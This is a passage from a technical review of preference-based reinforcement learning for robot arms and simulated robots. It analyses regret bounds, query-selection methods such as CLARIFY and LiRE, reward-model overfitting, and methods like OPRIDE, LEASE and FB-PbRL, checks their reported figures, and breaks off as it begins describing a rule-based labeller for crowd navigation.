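The recordings so far could show any mixture of good and bad behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) study how much a set of expert demonstrations reduces the need for later comparisons. Their method, BRIDGE, uses the demonstrations to train an imitating policy and a model of the dynamics. It then constructs a set of policies around the imitating policy that should contain the expert's policy with high probability. The set's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. BRIDGE then runs pairs of policies from this set and collects preferences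 between them.

The result limits *regret*, the total shortfall over T rounds of comparison, where each round counts the average shortfall of the two policies. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the limit is

√T × √(ln(1 + T/n)) + √T / √(n × γ_min).

Here γ_min is the probability of the rarest state and action that the expert visits at a given step. With 100 rounds and a γ_min of 0.01, the expression equals 18.3 for 100 demonstrations, 6.2 for 1,000 and 2.0 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in demonstrations cuts the limit to about a third. Without demonstrations, the method could waste comparisons on policies unlike any expert's.

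In experiments on two small discrete problems and two simulated robots, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation alone or online preference learning without demonstrations. The theoretical boundary, however, is very loose. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, the same γ_min, 95% confidence and 10,000 demonstrations, the printed formula gives a radius of about 28. The distance it limits can't exceed about 1.4, so the boundary would exclude nothing. Macuglia and colleagues also report that performance depends on the radius. A large radius hardly narrows the search, and a small one can exclude the best policy.

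The theorem requires demonstrations from the best policy, and enough of these would make comparisons unnecessary. It also assumes that the learner can act between comparisons and already knows which features of a trajectory determine preferences. A laboratory whose recordings vary in skill and whose robot arm can't yet practise meets neither of the first two conditions. Still, the result supports using any expert recordings to rule out poor policies before asking for the first comparison.

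### What the assumptions exclude

All these bounds assume that the true reward is among the candidates and that people's answers follow a known curve, usually Bradley-Terry, with independent mistakes. They don't account for systematic bias. If a person always prefers faster clips because small spills are hard to see, more labels will make the laboratory more confident in the wrong reward, and the real gap won't shrink with √N_p. The bounds also don't account for labellers who want different things or whose answers get worse as they tire.

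The analyses of offline learning also assume that the true dynamics, or the true value functions, are among the candidates, and that the program can solve its optimisation problems exactly. Yang and colleagues need a stronger condition called *Bellman completeness*, which requires that computing one step of reward plus the discounted value of what follows, using any candidate value function, always produces another candidate. A neural network trained for a limited time on a few labels is not guaranteed to satisfy any of these conditions. Most of the proofs also concern comparisons of whole trajectories, not short segments.

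### Why no bound shows that ten labels are enough

Yang and colleagues say their theory agrees with their finding that about ten queries usually give reasonable performance. They argue that a large set of recordings already contains the information about dynamics, so the labels are needed only to learn the reward. This can explain why offline learning might need fewer labels than online learning, but the number ten doesn't follow from it.

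The most favourable bound above, Theorem 6.1 for simulated clips, shows how far the theory is from such a number. Suppose that the dynamics are known, returns lie between 0 and 1, there are only two candidate rewards, the required confidence is 95% and the unspecified constant is 1. With ten labels, the label gap is

2 × 5.09 × √(ln(40)/10) ≈ 6.2.

The bound gives no information while it is above 1, because no policy can fall short by more than that. It drops below 1 only after about 380 labels and reaches 0.1 after about 38,000. If returns can be as high as 10, the bound reaches one tenth of the maximum only after about 7 billion labels.

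These upper limits don't show that ten labels are too few. If the two candidate rewards predict opposite answers about some pair, with a gap of 1 in each direction, a majority vote over 11 labels picks the right reward about 95% of the time. The lower bounds don't settle the question either. When the best trajectory appears in one recording out of 20, Zhan and colleagues' construction implies that with ten labels on random pairs, every method falls short by at least 0.046 on average for some reward, with returns between 0 and 1. A very good policy could still fall short by that much. But in the example with slow and fast stages, learning fails as badly with a million labels as with ten.

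## Which comparisons can people answer reliably, and which answers say most?

Selection rules favour pairs for which the reward models give no clear preference, and people often have no clear preference between the same clips. If two clips show the arm lifting the cup at almost the same speed, the models may split evenly over which is better, and people might too. Their answers would use up part of the query budget and improve the reward model very little.

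### Where models and people are both undecided

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, argue that disagreement tends to select such pairs. They assume that each reward model estimates a clip's return (its total reward) with an independent random error, of the same typical size for every clip. The variance of the predicted probabilities is then highest when two clips have equal true returns and falls as the returns move apart. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, their approximation gives a variance of 0.063 for equal returns, 0.038 for a difference of 2 and 0.011 for a difference of 4.

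Real reward models often make larger errors on unusual clips, so they can also disagree about pairs that a person would find easy. When two clips are nearly identical, each model makes nearly the same error on both, so the errors cancel and every model predicts about 0.5. Rules that count votes can still rank such a pair highly, as in the earlier four-model example, so they are especially prone to picking pairs that nobody can tell apart.

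An unreliable answer carries little information. As noted earlier, an answer from a person who is right 95% of the time carries at most 0.71 bits. That limit falls to 0.19 bits at 75% accuracy and 0.03 bits at 60%, so it takes about 25 answers at 60% accuracy to provide as much information as one at 95%.

Mu and colleagues tested how human accuracy depends on the difference in return between two clips. The researchers, who knew the tasks well, did the labelling themselves. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, chose the better clip in each pair, and checked their choices against the hidden true reward. They answered 60 queries at each size of difference, and agreement with the true ranking fell as the difference shrank. With 60 answers, the margin of error can reach 13 percentage points, so the experiment shows the trend more reliably than the exact error rate at any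 one difference.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *CLARIFY*, again labelling the pairs themselves. They used return differences of 300, 100 and 10 for robot arms turning a dial or hammering a nail, and 30, 10 and 1 for a walking robot. As the difference grew, they skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes. Their instructions listed what to look for in order of importance, which for the walking robot meant a stable stance, then speed, then upright posture. These criteria follow the parts of the benchmark's reward, so people unfamiliar with the task would probably agree with the reward less often.

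### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

CLARIFY is an offline method designed to avoid pairs that people would skip. It learns an *embedding*, which turns each clip into a list of 16 numbers, so that clips a person can easily rank end up far apart. The method works as follows:

1. Ask a batch of random queries, and let the person skip any pair that is too close to call.
2. Train a network to compute the embedding. Its loss pushes apart the two clips in each pair that the person ranked, and pulls together the two clips in each pair that the person skipped.
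3. In the same training, take the answered queries two at a time. Draw the two winners towards each other and the two losers towards each other, and push each winner away from the other query's loser.
4. Work out how often the person could answer at each distance, and filter new candidate pairs to favour the distances with mostly clear answers.
5. From the pairs that remain, ask about those on which the reward models disagree most. Retrain the embedding and the reward models, and repeat until the budget runs out.

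Pairing queries makes better use of a few labels, because 50 answered queries form 1,225 pairs. It also uses which option the person preferred, while the loss in step 2 uses only whether the person could answer.

Suppose that a third of the candidate pairs are close together in the embedding, a third are at a medium distance and a third are far apart, and that the person could answer 20%, 50% and 80% of them respectively. CLARIFY's filter averages two sets of weights. One is proportional to how much the share of clear pairs exceeds the share of unclear ones, or zero if it doesn't, and the other is proportional to the ratio of the clear share to the unclear share. After filtering, about 2% of the remaining candidates are close pairs, 10% are medium and 88% are far apart, and the person could answer about 76% of them, compared with 50% before.

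Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with a synthetic labeller that skipped a pair if the two clips' total rewards differed by less than 50% of an average clip's total. CLARIFY scored highest on all nine simulated tasks, and on eight when they raised the threshold to 70%. They had improved the recordings for several tasks beforehand so that the skipping would not make every method fail.

The CLARIFY paper also compares its method with OPRL, which selects queries by disagreement alone. Its authors answered the queries about the walking robot themselves, in three runs of 100 queries for each method. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's queries, and 87% of those answers agreed with the true reward. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%. Per 100 queries, that is about 55 correct and 8 wrong labels for CLARIFY, against 36 correct and 18 wrong for OPRL. The resulting policies had average returns of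 421 for CLARIFY and 266 for OPRL, compared with 830 for a policy trained on the true reward.

### Do easy pairs teach less?

The best pairs to ask about are those that a person can judge easily but whose outcome the reward models still predict with low confidence. An example is an upright cup against a tilted one, when no earlier label has covered tilting. If the models already predict that a walking robot beats a fallen one, that comparison is just as easy for a person, but the answer adds almost no information.

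When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on turning a dial and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweeping an object into a target area. They suggest that the queries had become too alike. The models may also have been able to predict most of the answers, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The table shows how often the synthetic labeller could answer and how well the resulting policies performed. The baseline trains an ordinary reward model without selecting queries by disagreement. Scores are success rates in percent, except for walking, where they are returns.

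| Task | Clear queries: baseline | Clear queries: OPRL | Clear queries: CLARIFY | Score: baseline | Score: OPRL | Score: CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 47% | 32% | 76% | 14.5 | 57.3 | 77.5 |
| Hammering | 50% | 13% | 63% | 0.1 | 14.8 | 26.8 |
| Sweeping | 37% | 26% | 69% | 23.3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| Walking | 36% | 16% | 47% | 323 | 646 | 796 |

OPRL selected fewer clear pairs than the baseline on every task, which confirms that selecting for disagreement conflicts with selecting for clarity. But OPRL also produced better policies. If the shares for hammering held for all 1,000 queries, it learned more from about 130 usable labels than the baseline did from about 500. This would support the objection that labels on easy pairs are less informative. CLARIFY outperformed both methods by combining clarity with disagreement.

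The comparison between OPRL and the baseline is less reliable than it looks, because the method is probably mislabelled in one set of results. In a separate test of different query budgets, the baseline scores 57.3 for the dial and 61.0 for sweeping with 1,000 queries, which are exactly OPRL's scores in the main results.

The synthetic labeller also favours CLARIFY, because it gives no answer at all to close pairs and a perfect answer to every other pair. With someone who could answer close pairs correctly, avoiding them might lose information. The S-EPOA study gives some evidence on this. Its method works online. It first trains a robot to perform varied skills without a reward, then scores pairs of clips from different skills by

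(1 + difference in estimated return) × (1 + variance of predicted preferences),

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with 0.6 on both scores 2.56, more than the 2.40 of a pair with a difference of 0.2 and a variance of 1. With a noisy synthetic labeller, whose answers about close pairs were unreliable, this rule raised the share of distinguishable queries from 24% to 46% on a running task, but only from 36% to 38% for a walking four-legged robot. Mu and colleagues report that S-EPOA also learned faster with a labeller that never made mistakes. The gain may have come partly from the varied skills, so it does not show that clear pairs are better for a perfect labeller.

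### Building ranked lists

Comparing clips in a planned order can also yield more training data from the same number of answers. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, a method that builds a ranked list of clips from ordinary comparisons. LiRE starts with one clip and adds others by *binary search*. The person compares each new clip with one in the middle of the list. The search then continues in the upper half if the new clip is better and in the lower half if it is worse. If the person calls the two equal, the new clip joins the old one's group. The finished list gives a label for every pair of clips in it.

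Eight clips form 28 pairs, so a full ranking yields 28 labels. Without ties, eight clips can be ranked in 40,320 ways, but 15 two-way answers can distinguish at most 32,768 rankings, so any method needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. LiRE's search needs up to 17: one to place the second clip, two each for the third and fourth, and three each for the other four.

Those 28 labels give less information than 28 separate answers. The order of eight clips gives at most 15.3 bits, and the labels the person did not give follow logically from the ones they did. But the list puts all the clips on one scale. If A beats B and B beats C, training on all three pairs tends to make the reward model put a larger gap between A and C than between neighbours. Separate pairs rarely give this information about the relative size of preferences.

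The drawback is that the person sees fewer different clips. Seventeen separate pairs could show 34 clips instead of eight. Choi and colleagues normally limited each list to 100 answers, which was enough to rank about 47 clips and produced about 11 training pairs per answer on average. With 100 random pairs, they could have covered up to 200 clips.

LiRE also changes the reward model by using each clip's total reward, kept positive, as the clip's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, while most methods use the exponential of the total. The table shows success rates after 500 answers from a synthetic labeller, separating the effect of this linear score from that of the lists.

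| Task | Random pairs, exponential | Ranked lists, exponential | Random pairs, linear | Ranked lists, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 |
| Turning a dial | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Pulling a lever | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 |

Ranked lists helped with either score, but most of the improvement on the dial task came from the linear score. On a button-pressing task, 100 answers in ranked lists gave a better policy than 2,000 answers about random pairs, with either score. That policy also beat one trained on the true reward, so this task may not be a good guide to how many answers other tasks need.

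Choi and colleagues also collected 200 answers for each method from one of the researchers, using another button-pressing dataset. With the linear score, the success rate was 90.7% for ranked lists and 43.3% for random pairs. With the exponential score, it was 78.3% and 38.0%. These differences are large, but they come from one person's answers on one task.

The benefit of ranked lists depends on how finely a person can tell clips apart. When Choi and colleagues made the synthetic labeller call more pairs equal, LiRE's advantage shrank, and on one task it nearly disappeared. Selecting clips by disagreement improved LiRE on two tasks but hurt it on a third, perhaps because too many of the selected clips were similar.

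In the CLARIFY experiments, LiRE usually did worse than CLARIFY. However, Mu and colleagues discarded pairs that were too close to call, whereas the original LiRE learns from them as ties. Their results therefore don't show which method would work better with a person who can say that two clips are equal.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a list ranks seven clips from A (worst) to G (best), and a new clip H is better than all of them. The search first compares H with D, the middle clip. If the person mistakenly prefers D, the search moves to A, B and C, and correct answers place H just above C. H then ranks below D, E, F and G, so one wrong answer produces four wrong labels among the 28 pairs, whereas it would produce only one if each pair were compared separately.

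The mistake can also put later clips in the wrong place. Suppose the next clip, I, belongs between F and G, and the search starts with H, which is now fourth of eight. The person correctly says that I is worse than H, so the search again moves down to A, B and C. Clip I ends up below D, E and F, which adds three more wrong labels even though every answer about I was correct.

People are more likely to swap two neighbouring clips in a ranking than to confuse the best clip with a middling one, and swapping neighbours usually makes only one label wrong. But binary search often ends by comparing neighbours, which get closer in quality as the list grows, so building a long list involves many of the hardest comparisons. Allowing ties reduces this problem. With ties, Choi and colleagues' lists of about 47 clips had only nine groups on average.

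The LiRE experiments tested the effect of mistakes by randomly reversing up to 30% of the synthetic labeller's answers. LiRE lost less performance than random pairs with the same linear score, and on the lever task it did better with 30% of answers reversed than random pairs did with none. Random reversals are harsher than human errors in one respect, because they affect easy pairs as often as hard ones. But they don't imitate a person who repeatedly makes the same mistake or whose preferences are circular. Someone might prefer A to B for speed, B to C for smoothness and C to A for safety, and no single ranked list can represent all three answers.

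A list also has to grow one answer at a time, which Choi and colleagues note could take longer than collecting separate pairs in parallel. A laboratory with several labellers could give each a separate list, but then no shared clips would connect the lists.

### Ranking or picking in one question

A person could also judge several clips in a single query, but more informative answers don't always save time. In the word study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, picking one item from four was slightly faster overall than ranking all four. Picking a word and labelling it positive or negative has eight possible answers, so each answer gives at most 3 bits. Ranking four words and marking where the positive ones end has 24 × 5 = 120 possible answers, or at most 6.9 bits. Dividing by the measured times gives a maximum of 0.46 bits per second for picking, 0.40 for ranking and 0.23 for a simple label.

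Each extra word added about 0.6 seconds to picking and 4.4 seconds to ranking. These times may not apply to clips, because a person has to watch every clip whether they pick one or rank them all.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues learn from a ranking by treating it as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three clips have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the best clip first with probability 0.67 and then orders the other two correctly with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. Choi and colleagues also tried this model for LiRE, but splitting the lists into pairs worked better in most cases.

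### Telling people what to look at

A comparison can be hard because the clips differ in several ways at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore focus both the query and the person's attention on one or two features. Their robot starts with demonstrations from someone who may have neglected part of the task, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup.

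An earlier method uses the demonstrations to identify which features the person taught poorly, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. Merker and colleagues use both results to build an *informed prior*, a starting belief about the weights. The prior keeps what the person taught well, discards the demonstrations' evidence about the poorly taught features, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so choosing queries by information gain produces pairs that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which features it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on those.

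In simulation, the researchers tested two carrying tasks and varied which features the demonstrations taught poorly, for 20 cases in total. Compared with standard active learning, the informed prior improved the reward score by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in a case where the demonstrations had poorly taught both the distance to a person and the direction a utensil was pointing.

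Explanations worked less well in simulation, where adding them to standard active learning lowered the final score. If a person considers only the distance to the laptop, their answers can't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. With the informed prior, explanations helped early on when one feature was poorly taught, but performance then declined.

The results were better with people. Twelve participants each answered ten queries for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without explanations. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, participants did not significantly prefer the explanations, and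 one was unsure how much weight to give the named feature.

Without an explanation, the simulated person weighed every feature. Real people may find this hard, which could explain why explanations helped them more than the simulation predicted. The study also gave the robot a correct diagnosis of which features the demonstrations had taught poorly. In simulation, mistakes in this diagnosis discarded useful information and lowered the initial score.

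The robot-arm laboratory could use such explanations only if it had names for the features that matter. A neural reward model that takes raw joint angles and motor commands has no ready-made feature called "cup tilt". The recordings also have to include useful combinations of features. When Merker and colleagues had a robot carry a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter, few of their trajectories stayed away from both the cat and the stove, so few comparisons could teach the robot to balance those two goals.

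## How can a policy be trained from very few human answers?

Ten correct, informative labels can still lead to a bad policy because they cover at most a thousand recorded steps, while the policy may learn from predicted rewards for a million.

### How good labels lead to a bad policy

With thousands of adjustable weights, a reward network can fit ten labels perfectly in many different ways. Training also continues after the network ranks every labelled pair correctly. If the preferred clip's predicted total is higher by 1 in each pair, the loss is 0.313. Doubling every reward lowers the loss to 0.127, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.018, so the model becomes more confident without any new labels. It may also reward any detail that happened to separate the winning clips from the losing ones. If the arm's elbow was high in most of the winning clips, a high elbow may earn as much reward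 as an upright cup. This is *overfitting*, where a model fits a few examples closely but fails on others.

Policy training then favours behaviours whose rewards the network overestimates, and a more thorough search finds larger errors. Suppose several behaviours are equally good, and the network's errors on their total rewards are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy can choose among 10 behaviours, the one with the highest prediction is on average about 1.5 worse than predicted. The gap grows to 2.5 with 100 behaviours and 3.2 with 1,000.

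More recordings don't solve this problem. An ordinary offline algorithm tends to avoid actions with little data, but a posture can occur in thousands of recordings and in none of the labelled clips. The algorithm can then predict well what follows that posture, but it has no safeguard against errors in the posture's estimated reward.

A reward fitted to a few answers can be worse than no reward. In the OPRIDE experiments, Yang and colleagues also trained policies with every reward set to zero, and these averaged 36.7 on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. With rewards learned from ten labels, OPRL averaged 12.2, and the Preference Transformer, a reward model that takes the order of steps into account, averaged 26.9. Each did worse than zero reward on six of the seven tasks. On the sweeping task, the two learned rewards scored 6.8 and 8.0, compared with 29.0 for zero reward and 24.9 for the true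 reward with its sign reversed. Zero reward can do better because an offline algorithm without a reward still stays close to the recorded behaviour.

The zero-reward experiments need to be replicated, though. Without rewards, the algorithm has no basis for ranking one recorded action above another, so it should do little more than imitate the recordings. Yet the OPRIDE paper reports a score of 1.2 for imitation on pushing an object, where zero reward scored 57.5.

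Yang and colleagues tested the effect of reward errors more directly in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They used a pretrained system that can turn any reward into a policy without further training. On two tasks with a simulated walking robot, the system's returns were substantially lower with rewards fitted to comparisons than with the true rewards. They call this reward overoptimisation, but the test shows only that the learned reward was poor. It does not show that predicted reward rose while real performance fell.

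### Discounting the future where estimates disagree

One remedy leaves the learned reward as it is and limits how far the policy relies on it. Offline algorithms usually build up value estimates one step at a time:

value now = predicted reward + γ × value of the next state.

In addition to the query selection described earlier, OPRIDE changes the discount factor γ. It keeps two value estimates for each recorded step and measures how much they differ. In each training batch, it lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps with the largest differences.

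Suppose a shortcut leads to a state worth 10 but passes through three such uncertain steps. If we ignore rewards along the way, the shortcut is worth 10 × 0.7³ = 3.4. A familiar route of the same length to a state worth 6 is worth 6 × 0.99³ = 5.8, so the policy takes the familiar route. If γ were 0.99 at every step, the policy would take the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues tested this rule with ten random queries per task, which separates its effect from that of query selection. The rule replaces a method that subtracts a penalty from uncertain rewards.

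| Task | No adjustment | Penalty on rewards | Lower discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an object from a bin | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Closing a door | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 |
| Closing a tap | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 |
| Inserting a peg | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Reaching a point | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Sweeping | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 |

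The lower discount factor beat the reward penalty on six of the seven tasks. It didn't improve peg insertion, the task on which OPRIDE's choice of queries helped most. A cautious method can keep a policy away from doubtful rewards, but it can't supply information missing from the labels. The rise on sweeping from 8.0 to 28.7 only brings the policy back to the level reached with zero reward.

The OPRIDE paper compares penalising rewards with lowering the discount factor a second time, apparently using OPRIDE's chosen queries. The scores for penalising rewards are identical to those for random queries in the table above, so this comparison adds no evidence.

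The rule's performance also depends on its settings. When the researchers varied the share of affected steps from 10% to 50%, the score for picking from a bin ranged from 71.4 to 93.3. Varying the lower discount factor from 0.5 to 0.95 gave almost the same range. In both tests, the chosen setting was the best on all four tasks, so the main results may somewhat overstate how well the rule works. A laboratory that can't run its robot arm wouldn't have these scores to help it choose the settings.

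A fixed share is a crude measure of uncertainty because the rule affects 30% of steps whether the reward model is nearly perfect or unreliable everywhere. Yang and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls gradually as the variance rises. It averaged 83.6 on the seven tasks, barely above the 83.5 for the fixed share.

Another weakness is that lowering γ is cautious only if later values are positive. If the next state is worth −10, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.7 changes its contribution from −9.9 to −7.0, which makes an uncertain step look better. Labels on clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, so later values may be negative. OPRIDE's theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a laboratory that centres its rewards on zero would have to shift them before using the rule.

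### Letting the reward model label new clips

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, try to make 100 labels do the work of 2,000. Their method has the reward model answer further queries itself:

1. Train seven networks on the recordings to predict the next state, and use the best five as a simulator.
2. Fit three reward models to the human labels.
3. While the policy trains, run it in the simulator from time to time, and form pairs from the resulting clips.
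4. Predict the label for each pair from the average of the three reward models. Keep the pair only if the average is confident and the models agree closely.
5. Refit the reward models to the human and generated labels together, and continue training the policy.

The filter keeps a pair only if the predicted winner's average probability is above 0.85 for simulated running robots or 0.95 for a robot hand. The standard deviation of the three predictions must also be below 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the offline algorithm. For example, predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80 average 0.93, but their standard deviation is 0.09, so the method discards the pair. The loss averages human and generated labels separately before adding them, which keeps thousands of generated labels from outweighing the 100 human ones.

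A generated label contains no new information about what the person wants, because the program computes it from the labels the person has already given. It may still help by training the reward models on the kind of behaviour that the current policy produces. But it can also reinforce the reward models' mistakes. Suppose that in the labelled clips, the arm always held the cup upright when it moved fast. All three reward models may learn to reward speed rather than keeping the cup upright, and predict that a fast, tilted carry beats a slow, upright one. Their predictions are confident and agree, so the pair passes the filter. Training on that label makes them more confident. The policy then carries the cup faster and tilts it more, so the next batch of simulated clips contains more such pairs. Only a human label on a fast, tilted carry, which the method doesn't collect, could stop the cycle.

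The filter removes some mistakes. On three robot-hand datasets, Liu and colleagues found that 87.4% of predicted labels were correct with the filter and 85.4% without it, although the improvements given in their text are mostly larger than those in their table. The reward models were still overconfident. If their probabilities were accurate, at most one in twenty of the labels kept at a threshold of 0.95 should have been wrong, but about one in eight was.

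In the researchers' plots for two datasets, the predicted rewards shrank into a narrow range without the filter and tracked the true rewards less closely than when no labels were generated. The effect on policy scores was smaller than those plots suggest. With conservative Q-learning, the unfiltered policies scored slightly higher on both datasets than policies trained without generated labels, and with another offline algorithm they scored slightly lower.

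Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the reward model's error that shows the trade-off between the number of labels and their accuracy. One term shrinks as the total number of labels grows, and at 95% confidence it falls from 0.41 for 100 labels to 0.04 after adding 10,000 generated ones. Another term is the share of generated labels that are wrong, multiplied by the largest possible loss. If one label in eight is wrong and a confident mistake gives a loss of at least −ln 0.05 = 3.0, this term is at least 0.38. The wrong labels then add about as much to the limit as the larger number of labels removes, and generating more clips would not reduce the term for wrong labels.

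The table shows average policy scores, where 100 matches an expert. *Implicit Q-learning* is an offline algorithm that estimates values only from recorded actions.

| Tasks | Offline algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels plus generated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (6 datasets) | Conservative Q-learning | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Running and hopping (6 datasets) | Implicit Q-learning | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
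| Robot hand (6 datasets) | Conservative Q-learning | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand (6 datasets) | Implicit Q-learning | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Averaged over the four rows, generated labels closed about half of the gap in scores between 100 and 2,000 human labels. More than two-thirds of the improvement in the top row, which appears to show a twentyfold reduction in human labels, came from a single dataset with a two-legged walker, where the scores had a standard deviation of 18 over three runs. With implicit Q-learning, generated labels fell far short on two datasets that mix moderate and expert behaviour. On one of them, a one-legged hopper scored 94.3 with 2,000 human labels and 55.9 with LEASE. Liu and colleagues think the expert recordings varied too little for the simulator to produce usefully different clips.

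With only 20 labels, LEASE's average score for running and hopping fell from 64.4 to 63.6, and its average for the robot hand fell from 71.3 to 68.6. The LEASE paper attributes these small losses partly to the benchmark's simple rewards, so the result may not carry over to a task in which several goals compete.

### Learning what can happen before asking what is wanted

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* introduces FB-PbRL, a method that makes more use of the unlabelled recordings. A policy's return depends on how often it visits each state and on the reward there. Only the rewards depend on what the person wants, while the visits depend on how the arm moves, which can be learned from the recordings without labels.

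FB-PbRL uses two networks to predict which states the arm will visit. The *forward* network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and outputs a list of numbers summarising where the arm will go if it takes that action and then follows the policy for task z. The *backward* network B takes a possible destination state and outputs a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until the *dot product* of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching numbers) predicts how often the arm will visit that destination, with later visits discounted.

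This makes it possible to compress any reward r into a single task vector:

z = the average of B(s) × r(s) over the recordings,

value of action a in state s = F(s, a, z) · z.

Suppose the lists have two numbers, the first for time near the shelf and the second for time near the drawer. Lifting the cup has F = (8, 1) and pulling the drawer handle has F = (2, 9). If the task is to reach the shelf, z is (1, 0), and the two actions have values 8 and 2. If the task is to reach the drawer, z is (0, 1), and the values are 1 and 9. (The example leaves out that F also changes with z.) After pretraining, the system can produce a policy for any task once it has the task's vector.

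The laboratory has labels instead of rewards, so it searches for the vector that best explains them. FB-PbRL averages B over the steps of each clip, which gives one list of numbers per clip, b₁ and b₂. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z · (b₁ − b₂))).

This step assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of B's outputs, so the search has to find only a few hundred numbers instead of all the weights in a reward network. It also assumes that those outputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled across the recordings, which pretraining encourages.

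While B stays frozen, the search is also *convex*. If x is the winning clip's list minus the losing clip's, the loss for one label is ln(1 + exp(−z · x)). For any two task vectors, the loss at their midpoint is never higher than the average of their two losses, and the same holds for the sum of the losses over all labels. The program therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

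The loss is no longer convex once B can change as well. Suppose z and x are single numbers and the program can adjust both. The settings z = 1, x = 1 and z = −1, x = −1 each give a product of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Their midpoint, z = 0, x = 0, gives a loss of 0.693, so the loss rises between two equally good solutions. The guarantee also requires the length of z to be free, whereas FB-PbRL keeps it fixed.

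A convex search finds the vector z that best fits the labels, but that vector may still be wrong, because ten labels can't determine a few hundred numbers. Under the assumptions Yang and colleagues make, z · B(s) gives a reward for every state, so z acts as a small reward model, although they describe FB-PbRL as not using one. It can also overfit, though it has far fewer ways to do so than a full network.

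The frozen networks may also be inaccurate for the task vector inferred from the labels, because they were pretrained on random task vectors, since nobody knew then which tasks would matter. FB-PbRL therefore adds fine-tuning, which alternates between improving z and B on the labels and improving F and B on the recordings, with the current z as the task. Fine-tuning specialises the networks in the desired behaviour, but the convexity guarantee no longer holds.

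Yang and colleagues compared both versions with OPRL, using recordings of a program exploring without a goal and 2,000 synthetic labels per task. The table shows each robot's average return over four tasks.

| Simulated robot | OPRL | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
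| Point mass (moving to a corner) | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The paper reports an average of 345 for the search alone on the cheetah, but the four scores average 424. Fine-tuning helped every robot, and the point mass did poorly without it.

Much of the improvement probably comes from pretraining rather than from replacing the reward network with a task vector. When the researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained networks with an ordinary reward model, the average scores were 537 for the cheetah, 601 for the walker and 714 for the quadruped, which are lower than FB-PbRL's but higher than OPRL's.

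To measure label savings, Yang and colleagues reduced the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 on the quadruped tasks, and performance fell by only about 10%. With 200 pairs, FB-PbRL still outperformed PSM, a pretrained system that had received true rewards for 10,000 steps. But all 2,000 pairs came from 400 clips, so each clip appeared in ten comparisons on average. If the smaller set used the same clips, 200 pairs were enough to show each clip about once, and the other 1,800 mostly refined a rough ranking that the first 200 had already provided. The result supports using a few hundred labels, but it doesn't show that ten would be enough.

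Results with human labels were closer. On two existing datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and 89.0, against 76.3 and 75.1 for DPPO, a method that trains a policy from preferences without a reward model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first dataset, where FB-PbRL scored lower, was too small for good pretraining. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL scored 71.2 and LiRE, which uses ranked lists, scored 70.0.

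Pretraining also can't learn about places that the recordings seldom show. The point mass scored 927 when the goal was the top left corner, but only 6 when it was the bottom right, which the recordings rarely reached. OPRL scored 53 on the bottom-right goal. The method would suit the robot-arm laboratory best if the recordings are varied and many tasks will share them, because one round of pretraining can serve all the tasks. After pretraining, fine-tuning on the walker tasks took about an hour to overtake the strongest competing method.

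### Letting a machine answer the queries

A laboratory can also avoid human answers by having a program compare the clips. In experiments, synthetic labellers do this by looking up the true reward, but a real task doesn't have one, so somebody has to decide how the program should rank the clips.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, wrote such a rule for a robot that moves through a crowd. Their recordings come from a simulation with six pedestrians, in which the robot reached its goal 76.2% of the time and collided 23.6% of the time. For each pair of clips, the rule works as follows:

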